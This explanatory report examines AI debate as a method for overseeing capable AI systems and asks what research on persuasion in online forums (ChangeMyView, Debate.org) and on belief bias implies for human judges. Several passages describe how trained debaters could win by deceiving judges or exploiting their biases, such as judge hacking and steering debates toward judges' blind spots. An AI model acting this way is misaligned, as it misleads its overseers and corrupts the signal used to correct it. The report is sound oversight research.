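# What online argumentation research implies for debate as an AI oversight method

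## What is AI debate, and what can online argument tell us about it?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a training method. Developers would reward a system for winning, hoping that the most reliable way to win is to argue for the correct answer.

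Such a method is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. This depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. Sometimes they can, even when they couldn't do the task themselves. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip joint by joint, but most would recognise a good one. In other cases, raters cannot see the flaws in the work, so they reward whatever looks right. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of program code whose behaviour the judges cannot work out by reading it. Researchers use the term "scalable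 oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided.

### The 2018 game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
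5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest this instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." During training, a model plays against a copy of itself, much as Go programs do. After training, users can skip the argument and use only the answer from the second step.

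Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would choose it. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument, each picking the most damaging reply available, and never list everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the summer temperatures. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii midway, she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient rebuttal to Alaska.

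Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The tree of all possible games is far too large to inspect, but a novice can count the score at the end of one game between strong players, and the result is evidence about which opening moves were good. Similarly, one debate between strong opponents is supposed to stand in for all the arguments they did not make.

In the original game, both debaters may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign the correct answer to one debater and an incorrect answer to the other, so that researchers can count how often the correct answer wins. These experiments measure whether a debater can win by lying. A high success rate for liars would be a bad sign, but it wouldn't show that a debater free to choose its answer would lie.

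### The central assumption

Debate as an oversight method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The intuition is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) says that truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. This requirement is more demanding, because a debater can refute a lie and still lose if the judge does not follow the refutation or dislikes it. This report uses "truth advantage" to mean how much easier it is to win over the judge from the correct side when both debaters are equally skilled.

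Irving and colleagues regard the claim as an empirical matter, and the answer may differ between settings. In their own test, two programs could see a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. With six random pixels the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and after a debate the honest program won 88.9% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable. The unaided judge chose among ten digits and the debate judge between two, although the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit beforehand, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4%. The result is encouraging about the structure of the game,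 but it is weak evidence about arguments in words, because neither program could misreport a pixel and the judge had no opinions about digits.

### What the complexity theorem guarantees

The 2018 paper also contains a theorem that is easy to over-interpret. In the theorem, the judge is not a human but a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. If a single system presents an answer with supporting evidence, such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Debate extends this to PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For each problem in PSPACE, there is some fast judge that reaches the right answer when two systems debate optimally using polynomially many statements.

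Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob identifies which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process until they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range of 2<sup>100</sup> numbers takes about a hundred halvings. The judge can therefore catch a false total with some addition and one primality test, even though no computer could check the total by brute force.

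So a judge's lack of computing power need not limit what debate can establish. This result is surprising, but it doesn't show that a human is a good enough judge. The theorem assumes that the judge applies a suitable rule without error, that the debaters play perfectly, and that the question can be divided so that if the whole claim is false, at least one part must be false too. Few disputes about policy or medicine can be divided that way. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity arguments as "analogies only" and worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because people suffer from belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether they believe its conclusion instead of by its logic. Irving and colleagues conclude from the theorem only that debate works above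 some threshold of judging ability, and they leave open whether people are above it.

Later theory has refined the game without closing this gap. Theorists now prove results about protocols that constrain the debaters and specify how the human judge should evaluate their arguments (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might one day argue that a debate-trained system is safe, and it lists "good human input" as a separate assumption. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol that tolerates a judge who is wrong on a small fraction of questions. But, as Irving notes, that fraction depends on which questions are counted. Judges might err on one in a hundred of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters might steer nearly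 every debate towards that one.

### Consultancy

To test whether the opponent helps, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert, the consultant, argues unopposed for one of two answers. The answer is assigned at random, with a 50% chance of being correct. The judge sees both answers, can question the consultant, and chooses when to stop. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads the same amount of argument per round in both protocols.

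Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, one person relies on one unreliable expert, but the consultant deliberately misleads half the time, while an ordinary model might do so only occasionally. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%. Recchia and colleagues observe that overseers in practice are tempted to defer to a system they know is usually right, and consultancy does not reproduce this temptation. In the 2023 experiment, judges were correct 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. This is evidence that an opponent helps when the expert is wrong half the time, but weaker evidence about how much one would help with an assistant that is right nine times in ten.

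### The case for studying judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that whether debate works depends on how well people judge, and that this has to be learned from experiments on people, not from machine learning research. Because language models in 2019 could not hold a serious argument, Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters instead, for instance two experts in a field, one of them lying, before a judge who knows nothing about the field.

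They think of debate as an amplifier. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, debate could produce better verdicts than the judge could reach alone. But it would train debaters to confirm a judge's prejudices if the judge enjoys hearing them confirmed. This suggests a threshold of ability above which debate helps, though they call the idea only an intuition and note that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

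Much of their paper describes what a fair test would require. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the false one has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and a complete proof must be too long to fit into the debate, or there is nothing to argue about. The judge also needs some facts to check, so a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be a poor topic. The dishonest debater must not reveal the lie by hesitating or looking shifty, since an AI system would do neither. Their informal trials show that details can matter a lot. In one debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the dishonest debater after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges, including several who only read the transcript, identified the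 honest side.

The hardest requirement to meet is a debater who lies well. Irving and Askell want to know whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and if the people playing the liar are unpractised or reluctant, honesty will win for reasons unrelated to the judge. They also ask whether some people are reliably better judges than others, whether that ability carries over between subjects, and whether training or teamwork improves it. They model these questions on research into "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and whose methods others could partly learn.

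Humans no longer need to stand in for AI debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debates that human participants judged. The questions about judges are still open, and UK AISI's current list of them is inspired by the 2019 paper.

### A toy model of the verdict

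A verdict can go wrong for several reasons, and it helps to consider them separately. The following model is only an illustration, with arbitrary numbers that are not fitted to data.

**log-odds that the correct side wins = truth advantage + (skill of the correct side − skill of the incorrect side) + judge's prior**

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Zero means an even contest, and a total of *L* gives a winning probability of 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>). Skill is the ability to persuade a judge of whichever side one argues. The prior is the judge's leaning before the debate, positive if it favours the correct answer. Suppose the truth advantage is 1.

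| Situation | Truth advantage | Skill difference | Prior | Log-odds | Correct side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, neutral judge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Equal skill, judge leans the wrong way | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| Weaker debater on the correct side, neutral judge | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |

The correct answer has the same advantage in all three rows, but in two of them judges still choose the wrong answer more often than not. In the second row, judges with a prior of −2 would choose correctly about 12% of the time without the debate. The debate more than doubles their accuracy, but their verdicts are still wrong nearly three times in four. A developer would be foolish to train on those verdicts, even though an experimenter could truthfully report a large improvement.

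Opposite errors also don't cancel out. If half the judges start at +2 and half at −2, the correct side wins 95% of the time with the first group and 27% with the second. The average is 61%, compared with 73% if all judges are neutral. Unequal skill has the same effect. If one debater is stronger by 1.5 and a coin toss decides who defends the truth, the correct side wins 65% of the time. This is one reason Irving and colleagues want equally strong debaters and like self-play, which matches their strength automatically.

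*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) also analyses real verdicts in log-odds, with one term for the baseline and one for whichever side used a rhetorical trick. The additive form is convenient, but the terms may well interact. If debate is an amplifier, as Irving and Askell suppose, the truth advantage depends on the judge and may be negative for a bad one. It could also change as both debaters improve together, even though the difference in their skill stays at zero.

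### A forum thread beside an AI debate

People have argued in public on the internet for decades, and researchers have studied these arguments to learn what changes minds. Their best source is ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to contest it, and award a mark called a delta to a reply that changed their view. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. A ChangeMyView thread resembles an AI debate in that somebody reads competing arguments and delivers a kind of verdict, but the two differ in most other respects.

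| | ChangeMyView thread | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | Chiefly the user who posted the opinion | A person or weaker AI model of the developer's choosing |
| Is the judge also a party? | Yes, the poster defends the opinion | No, though the judge may have a prior belief |
| Is there a correct answer? | Often none that anyone could look up | Yes in most experiments; in real use nobody knows it beforehand |
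| Does an equal opponent reply? | Not reliably | Yes, normally a copy of the same model |
| What earns the reward? | Changing the poster's view; several users can succeed | Winning the verdict; only one debater can |

Posters choose to join the forum and are expected to accept that they may be wrong or to want help changing their view. Moderators make them explain their reasons and answer their challengers. Developers, by contrast, can recruit judges, train them and dismiss the poor ones, so the share of posters who change their minds is a bad estimate of the share of judges who would. The estimate could be too high or too low, because posters are unusually willing to listen but probably also unusually attached to the topic. If the judge is a language model, findings about human readers apply only by analogy.

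A poster has also taken a side in front of an audience, and awarding a delta means conceding a point. In the toy model, nearly every thread starts with a prior against the challengers, whereas a hired judge may start at zero. Entrenchment on the forum, where people keep or harden a belief after meeting arguments against it, is therefore poor evidence that judges in general will not change their minds. It is better evidence about judges who already have an opinion, the case that worried Irving and colleagues in 2018.

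The most serious limitation of forum data is the lack of an answer key. The threads that Tan and colleagues quote concern whether drivers should choose their own speed and whether to legalise tontines, an old form of pooled annuity. A delta records that a reply changed someone's view, but not whether the change brought them closer to the truth. We can therefore use forum data to learn about two terms of the model, skill and the prior, but the data cannot by themselves measure the truth advantage. Anyone who infers that good arguments win from the fact that a certain kind of argument persuades has assumed what they set out to show. Forum arguments and AI debates differ less on value-laden questions, because AI debates on those questions have no answer key either.

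A misleading reply on the forum may also go unanswered. The poster can object, and other users sometimes do, but nobody has the task of rebutting a challenger, and most of those present are arguing on the same side. In a debate, each debater faces an equally able opponent who gains by exposing misleading statements, so a trick that works on ChangeMyView might fail. But Liu and colleagues remark that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

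The rewards for forum users and trained debaters differ in strength as well as in kind. Challengers on ChangeMyView collect deltas on a public leaderboard, and posters who award any give 1.5 on average, so one challenger can succeed without another failing. Challengers also have reputations and scruples, and they write under rules against low-effort replies. A debater in training is rewarded only for winning the verdict, over as many games as the developer will pay for. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, to be the default outcome of such training with current models unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. So if forum users seldom use a manipulative tactic, that is little reason to expect trained debaters to avoid it.

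## What changes people's minds in online discussions?

ChangeMyView opened in January 2013, and its rules make it unusually convenient for research. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) quote the main ones in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*. Posters must hold the opinion themselves, explain it in at least 500 characters and be ready to start answering within three hours. Anyone who replies directly must challenge some part of the opinion, "however minor", or ask a clarifying question. Posters whose view has changed "in some way" should award a delta and explain what changed and why, so researchers don't have to guess from the tone of a thread who persuaded whom.

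The change can be small. Malone (2017) reported for NPR on a thread in which Liz Weeks defended cash as a gift. Weeks held out through 35 pages of argument. Then someone accepted Weeks's account of what a gift is for and argued only that cash doesn't always serve that purpose, since people don't always know the best thing to buy themselves. Weeks called this "a very good point" and awarded a delta, but may still have favored cash.

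Tan and colleagues collected 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments, covering the forum from its opening until August 2015. They counted only deltas from the original poster, although other users can award them too. In threads with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, about 30% of posters changed their view. Individual users succeed much less often. In the threads on social, ethical, moral or political issues, 91.3% of users had never received a delta, according to *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026).

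Most of the later studies below reuse this corpus, so any agreement between them is evidence about only one set of conversations. The corpus does have an advantage over newer data because, as *I understand your perspective* (2026) points out, people wrote all of it before language models could have. Researchers have since posted AI-written replies on the forum without telling its users, so we can't be sure that people wrote everything in recent threads.

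### Timing and persistence

Challengers who reply early are more likely to change the poster's mind. In threads that attracted at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Tan and colleagues found that early entry also helped first-time participants, which suggests that the advantage isn't just due to experienced users reaching new posts sooner. Perhaps latecomers repeat points that the poster has already rejected, or the poster has stopped reading closely.

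Answering the poster's objections helps too, up to a point. A challenger's chances of earning a delta rise over the first few replies and then fall sharply, and none of the 129 exchanges with six or more replies from the challenger ended in one. Exchanges tend to stop once the poster gives in, so the long ones are mostly those in which the early arguments had already failed. The decline therefore doesn't show that long arguments harden people's views, and the overall pattern is a poor guide for a developer deciding how many rounds an AI debate should have.

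A poster is more likely to change their mind when more people challenge their view, though each additional challenger adds less. This seems to come from the variety of arguments rather than the number of people making them. When thread branches had the same number of replies, those with a single challenger succeeded more often than those with several. Frequent challengers also have higher success rates than occasional ones, but the success rates of users with at least 16 attempts did not rise over time. These users may have been more persuasive from the start, or may have improved while choosing harder posts.

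### Wording

Tan and colleagues paired each winning challenger with a losing challenger from the same thread, because comparing all successful replies with all unsuccessful ones would not separate good arguing from easy topics. They chose the loser whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with the winner's, measured as the number of distinct words in both replies divided by the number in either. Both challengers in a pair had tried to change the same person's mind about the same opinion, usually with similar points, so they differed largely in presentation. The procedure produced 3,456 pairs for developing the analysis and 807 for a single final test.

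Longer replies won more often. Word count alone identified the winner in about 60% of pairs based on opening replies and in 66% based on everything the two challengers wrote, compared with 50% for guessing. To remove the effect of length, the researchers cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Winners still used calmer language and more links to outside sources. Hedges such as "it could be the case" were more common in the full winning replies, but this difference disappeared after the cut.

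The best predictor of winning was using different content words from the original post while matching it more closely in common words like "the" and "of". Tan and colleagues suggest that new content words can be a sign of new information or a new perspective, which would be encouraging for anyone who hopes that argument informs people. But a false story that is new to the poster also contains new words, and a count of overlapping vocabulary cannot distinguish it from accurate information.

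These features predict success only weakly. A classifier that used just the overlap between reply and post picked the winner in 65.1% of the 807 final test pairs, against 59.6% for one that used the individual words of the replies. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave the same pairs to five language models, including OpenAI's o3. The models were right 54–57% of the time when they scored each reply without seeing the post, and 59–62% of the time when they saw it. The best method had a model rate each reply on six persuasion strategies, such as distraction and attacks on reputation, and passed the ratings to a small trained classifier. It reached 64.5%, about the same as the overlap classifier from 2016.

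Those models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using AI models in place of human judges to test which debates persuade people. It also suggests that much of the outcome depends on things other than the text of the two replies, presumably including the poster and luck, such as which reply the poster read first.

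### Signs that a poster is open to change

Tan and colleagues found it hard to predict which posters would change their minds. In a pilot test, they showed people pairs of original posts, one from a poster who later changed their mind and one from a poster who did not. The readers did no better than chance at telling which was which. A classifier achieved an AUC of 0.54, meaning it would correctly rank a random pair of such posters 54% of the time.

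Posters who later changed their minds wrote "I" more and "we" less, used calmer and more pleasant words, and laid out their reasons in more paragraphs. The words "help" and "please" were associated with openness, and "certain", "nothing" and "wrong" with resistance. These differences are statistically reliable but far too small for sorting individuals. A developer who tried to select open-minded judges by how they express their opinions would do little better than chance. Readers' existing beliefs and values are a more promising guide, and *Persuasion in Online Conversations* finds that persuasion is associated with alignment in the values that users express.

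### Reasons, feelings and concessions

We can learn little about what people argued from vocabulary and length. So in *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises*, Hidey, Musi and colleagues (2017) had people label the arguments in 78 threads, half of which had ended in a delta. Each thread was a dialogue between the poster and one challenger. Eight students marked the claims and the premises supporting them. Crowdworkers then classified each claim as an interpretation ("He probably went home"), a rational or emotional evaluation, an agreement or a disagreement. They classified premises by Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: logos (appeals to reason or factual evidence), pathos (appeals to feeling) and ethos (appeals to somebody's credibility).

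Rational evaluations, such as "His political program is very solid", made up 9% of the challenger's propositions in winning threads and 14% in losing ones. Hidey and colleagues suggest that evaluations are easier to reject because they depend on criteria that the poster may not share. Premises that appealed to both logic and emotion were more common in winning threads (23%) than in losing ones (17%). Successful challengers were also more likely to open by agreeing with something the poster had said.

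The sample is small, and the labels vary in reliability. Agreement between the crowd's majority and an expert was good for types of premise (0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but low for types of claim (0.46). The finding about opening agreements depends on how claims and premises follow one another, and these sequences did not differ significantly between winning and losing threads when the researchers used the expert's labels instead of the crowd's. They attribute this to very low counts.

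Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, looked for such moves on a much larger scale, using 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments from the same corpus. A language model described the tactics in each reply in a word or two. The researchers grouped about 1,700 of these phrases into ten strategies with a model's help, and a model then marked which strategies each reply used. Llama 3 models also read each thread up to a random point and rated from 1 to 10 how likely the poster was to change their opinion. The researchers then used logistic regression to relate the deltas to the strategies and these forecasts. A positive coefficient means that a strategy or forecast was associated with winning a delta.

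| Strategy | Coefficient | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding a point or offering a compromise | +0.86 | < 0.001 |
| Showing empathy | +0.39 | < 0.001 |
| Citing sources or expertise | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional language, including personal attacks | +0.02 | 0.805 |
| Naming limits or exceptions | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Changing the definition or framing of the issue | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Offering other explanations or counterexamples | −0.14 | 0.157 |
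| Logical reasoning or evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Direct challenge to the poster's reasoning | −0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Deflection or a change of topic | −0.48 | < 0.001 |

*Change My View*, a companion paper by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, gives the example of a poster who argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. One challenger began with "The problem with that line of thinking" and failed. Another began, in the paper's light paraphrase, "Beyond a point you are right". This challenger agreed that moving from $25,000 to $70,000 would probably be worth some boredom, then argued that money matters less once a person is comfortable, and that thread ended in a delta. The reply that won over Liz Weeks had the same structure.

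### How much weight the coefficients can bear

It is tempting to read the table as saying that concession more than doubles the odds of a delta, since *e*<sup>0.86</sup> is about 2.4, and that direct challenge cuts them by nearly a third. This would be correct if each strategy had one fixed effect. But the figures come from a model with interaction terms, which let the effect of a strategy vary with the language model's forecast. In a model of this kind, using a strategy changes the log-odds of a delta by

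**β + γ*p***

where β is the strategy's own coefficient, γ is the coefficient of the interaction term and *p* is the forecast, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The effect equals β only when *p* is 0, that is, when the language model gave the thread its lowest possible rating. Freeborn and colleagues do not report γ. If it were −1 for concession, the effect would fall from 0.86 to 0.36 at an even forecast and become slightly negative at a forecast of 0.9. If it were +1, the effect would grow instead. The published coefficients are therefore not average effects, and they don't settle how much concession helps in a typical thread, or even whether it does.

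The companion paper takes this model's better fit as a sign that concession is most predictive when the forecast is moderate. A single interaction term can't show this, because β + γ*p* either rises or falls steadily as *p* increases, so it cannot peak in the middle.

The forecasts were poor. Freeborn and colleagues compared their mean squared error with that of a reference forecast that always predicts the overall success rate. A positive skill score means an improvement on the reference. The larger Llama model scored −0.350, or −0.030 after the researchers rescaled its outputs, and the smaller one scored −0.222, or −0.022 after rescaling. Even the rescaled forecasts were slightly worse than the reference. Adjusting for the forecast in the regression therefore barely adjusts for how the conversation was going, and improving on such a baseline is only a modest achievement.

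Freeborn and colleagues also did not control for a reply's length, its position in the thread or the topic, as they acknowledge. Length is a particular worry because Tan and colleagues could pick the winner in 60–66% of pairs from length alone, and a reply that concedes a point before arguing against it is probably longer than a blunt refutation. Cause and effect could also be reversed, with challengers becoming conciliatory once a poster starts to give ground.

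A more careful count of concessions in this corpus found almost no difference between winning and losing replies. Musi and colleagues looked for sentences in which a challenger accepts one of the poster's points and then disputes another, joined by "but", "though", "however" or "while". An expert found 99 of these in winning replies and 130 in losing ones, and crowdworkers labelling a larger sample found 165 and 194. The losing replies contained more of the four connectives, so these counts don't show that losers conceded at a higher rate. The definition is narrower than Freeborn's category, which also includes offers of compromise and attempts to find common ground, and perhaps only the broader behaviour helps. The forum's rules may also blur the comparison, because people who have to challenge the poster politely will often concede something however good or bad their argument is.

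The negative coefficient for logic is weaker still, and we shouldn't conclude from it that reasoning backfires. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compared the forum's most successful persuaders with equally active users and found that the top persuaders were more likely to provide external evidence, which agrees with what Tan and colleagues found about links. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) analysed two samples of persuasive dialogues from outside the forum, one of 32 and one of 750, and detected no effect of logos or pathos in either. Ethos was associated with slightly *less* persuasion in both. Freeborn and colleagues warn that their label may pick up the mere mention of evidence instead of its effective use. Logical reasoning was also the most common strategy in their data, which is unsurprising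 because the forum values factual and evidence-based discussion, according to the linguistic study *Persuasive language*.

### From the poster to the judge

Even if better data confirmed the whole pattern, it would still be unclear what to expect from an AI debate, partly because a delta is easier to win than a verdict. If a good reply takes a poster from 90% to 70% sure of a wrong answer, it deserves a delta under the forum's rules, but a judge who moved just as far would still choose the wrong answer. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish posters who abandon their view from those who modify it and those who merely acknowledge a good point, but all three give the same delta.

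An average over all challengers could also hide the difference that debate depends on, between challengers who are right and those who are wrong. Logical argument might help challengers who are right and hurt those who are wrong, since their reasoning has more flaws for the poster to find. In a sample that mixes the two groups, these effects could largely cancel out. Concession might help both groups equally, in which case it would make challengers more persuasive without adding to the truth advantage. Researchers cannot test these possibilities without an answer key that shows which challengers are right.

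The finding about direct challenge looks worst for debate, since a debater's main job is to challenge the other side's claims, but the forum and AI debate differ in who is being challenged. On the forum, the person challenged also awards the delta. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that contesting something people take for granted makes them defensive and less willing to accept the evidence that follows. The poster also has to admit the error in public. In an AI debate, the person judging is not the one being challenged, and the opposing debater's feelings don't affect the verdict. A neutral judge loses nothing when Bob exposes Alice's mistake, and without such challenges may have no way to learn of it, as in consultancy.

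There is some evidence that bystanders react differently. Musi and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which students rated argumentative texts on issues they were not debating. The students agreed more with texts that presented and rebutted opposing arguments, rated their quality higher and had a better impression of the author. Putting a concession before the rebuttal did not improve their opinion of the argument. This is nearly the reverse of the forum pattern, and Musi and colleagues note that the students, unlike people in a live argument, had no face to lose. But rebutting an absent opponent in an essay is gentler than attacking one who can answer, and higher ratings do not show that the students judged the issues more accurately.

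Like entrenchment, the forum pattern is most likely to carry over to judges who already have an opinion, because Bob's attack on Alice's claim may then also be an attack on the judge's view. Bob would do better to imitate the successful reply about salaries and acknowledge what is right in the judge's view before showing where it fails. Debaters rewarded for winning could learn to do this whichever side they argue, while still attacking each other ruthlessly. This would help an honest debater overcome a judge's prejudice, but it would be just as useful to a dishonest debater trying to talk a judge out of a correct view.

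## How far do prior beliefs decide who is persuaded?

Researchers can learn little about a ChangeMyView reader beyond what that reader posts. Debate.org, where two users argued for and against a claim while others read and voted, kept much fuller records. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 of its debates and 198,759 votes. Voters gave their position before and after each debate. They also marked which debater had behaved better, spelled better, used more reliable sources and argued more convincingly, and the last of these counted most towards the total. On their profiles, users could state their politics and religion and take positions on a list of "big issues" such as abortion and the death penalty.

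The political and religious labels people chose for themselves matched their opinions well. Using only a user's positions on the big issues, a classifier could tell liberals from conservatives 92% of the time and atheists from Christians 83% of the time. Always guessing the more common label would have been right 58% and 53% of the time.

Durmus and Cardie then tried to predict how individual voters would react to debates between people of opposing ideologies. For politics, they predicted which debater a liberal or conservative voter would give more points. For religion, they looked only at atheist and Christian voters who changed their position, and predicted which debater had won them over. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

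| What they predicted | Always guessing the more frequent winner (pro or con) | Voter's ideology and opinions | Debaters' language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, debates on politics | 50.9 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 81.8 |
| Points, all topics | 51.8 | 74.0 | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| Changed minds, debates on religion | 56.1 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Changed minds, all topics | 57.3 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 65.7 |

In the political debates, predictions based on the ideology of the voter and the two debaters were over 20 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on the debaters' language. The language measures were crude, covering things like length, politeness and rhetorical questions, and a better reader would find more in the text. But a method that uses only the text has to make the same prediction for everyone who votes on a debate. Voters disagreed so often that such a method could not have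 scored above 75.4%, which is still lower than the score for ideology alone.

Among people who changed their minds about religion, however, ideology and language predicted equally well. Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language, but their evidence is much stronger for points than for persuasion. A liberal who gives a liberal more points may just be supporting an ally. But the test on changed minds excludes everyone who kept their original view, so it can't detect prior beliefs strong enough to prevent any change. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so some may have reacted to the person instead of the argument.

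*An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) presents similarly mixed evidence from a later model of debate audiences. The differences the model learned between audience members corresponded to their political affiliation, but its predictions also improved when it allowed for some elements of style that appeal to everyone.

### Strong views and weak ones

Ideology shows which way a reader leans but not how firmly. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to use a slider to mark their position on topics such as gun control and evolution, before and after reading a short text. Some read a balanced summary from ProCon.org, an educational website, and others read a web forum exchange that was either very factual or very emotional. Readers who started within half a point of either end of the scale moved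 by 0.43 points on average, and the rest moved by 0.51. With 5,185 responses, the difference is statistically significant, but it is only about 0.09 standard deviations.

These figures don't establish that people with extreme views are almost as easy to persuade as everyone else. They appear to measure how far readers moved but not in which direction, since a balanced summary has no side to move towards. No comparison group answered twice without reading anything, so some of the movement may come from people failing to put the slider back in the same place. The type of text made a bigger difference than the strength of people's views. Balanced summaries moved readers by 0.50 to 0.62 points and forum exchanges by 0.27 to 0.39, although professionals wrote the summaries and forum users wrote the exchanges.

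Lukin and colleagues also gave participants a short personality test. Adding the results to a classifier improved its predictions of how people would respond to emotional exchanges, raising its F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) from 0.44 to 0.56. The gain was much smaller for factual exchanges, from 0.46 to 0.49, and there was hardly any for balanced summaries. The researchers infer that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments. But the scores show only that personality helps predict responses, not which traits make people easier to persuade. If personality does matter most when arguments are emotional, that is a modest reason to keep AI debaters' language plain.

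### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Belief bias makes it hard for a debate judge to decide which argument is better. Deans-Browne and Singmann studied this in *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role ...*, published in *Cognition* in 2026. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes their three experiments. In the first, participants rated how true they considered eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", and then rated the quality of one argument about each. Good arguments offered statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as whether the argument was good.

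In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before answering the questions about belief. The result was the same, so those questions hadn't simply prompted people to take sides. The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own political leaning.

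Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, report a similar experiment with 152 Americans. On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above self-contradictory ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. Ratings differed by 1.95 points between the two ends of the seven-point belief scale.

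These figures compare the full belief scale with a single gap in argument quality. Each step on the belief scale made a difference of about 0.33 points, so two readers had to be more than four steps apart before the difference in their beliefs mattered more than the difference between a good argument and an appeal to authority. Belief therefore matters more than quality for people at opposite extremes, but not for people who mildly disagree. The ratio also depends on how bad the experimenters make the bad arguments.

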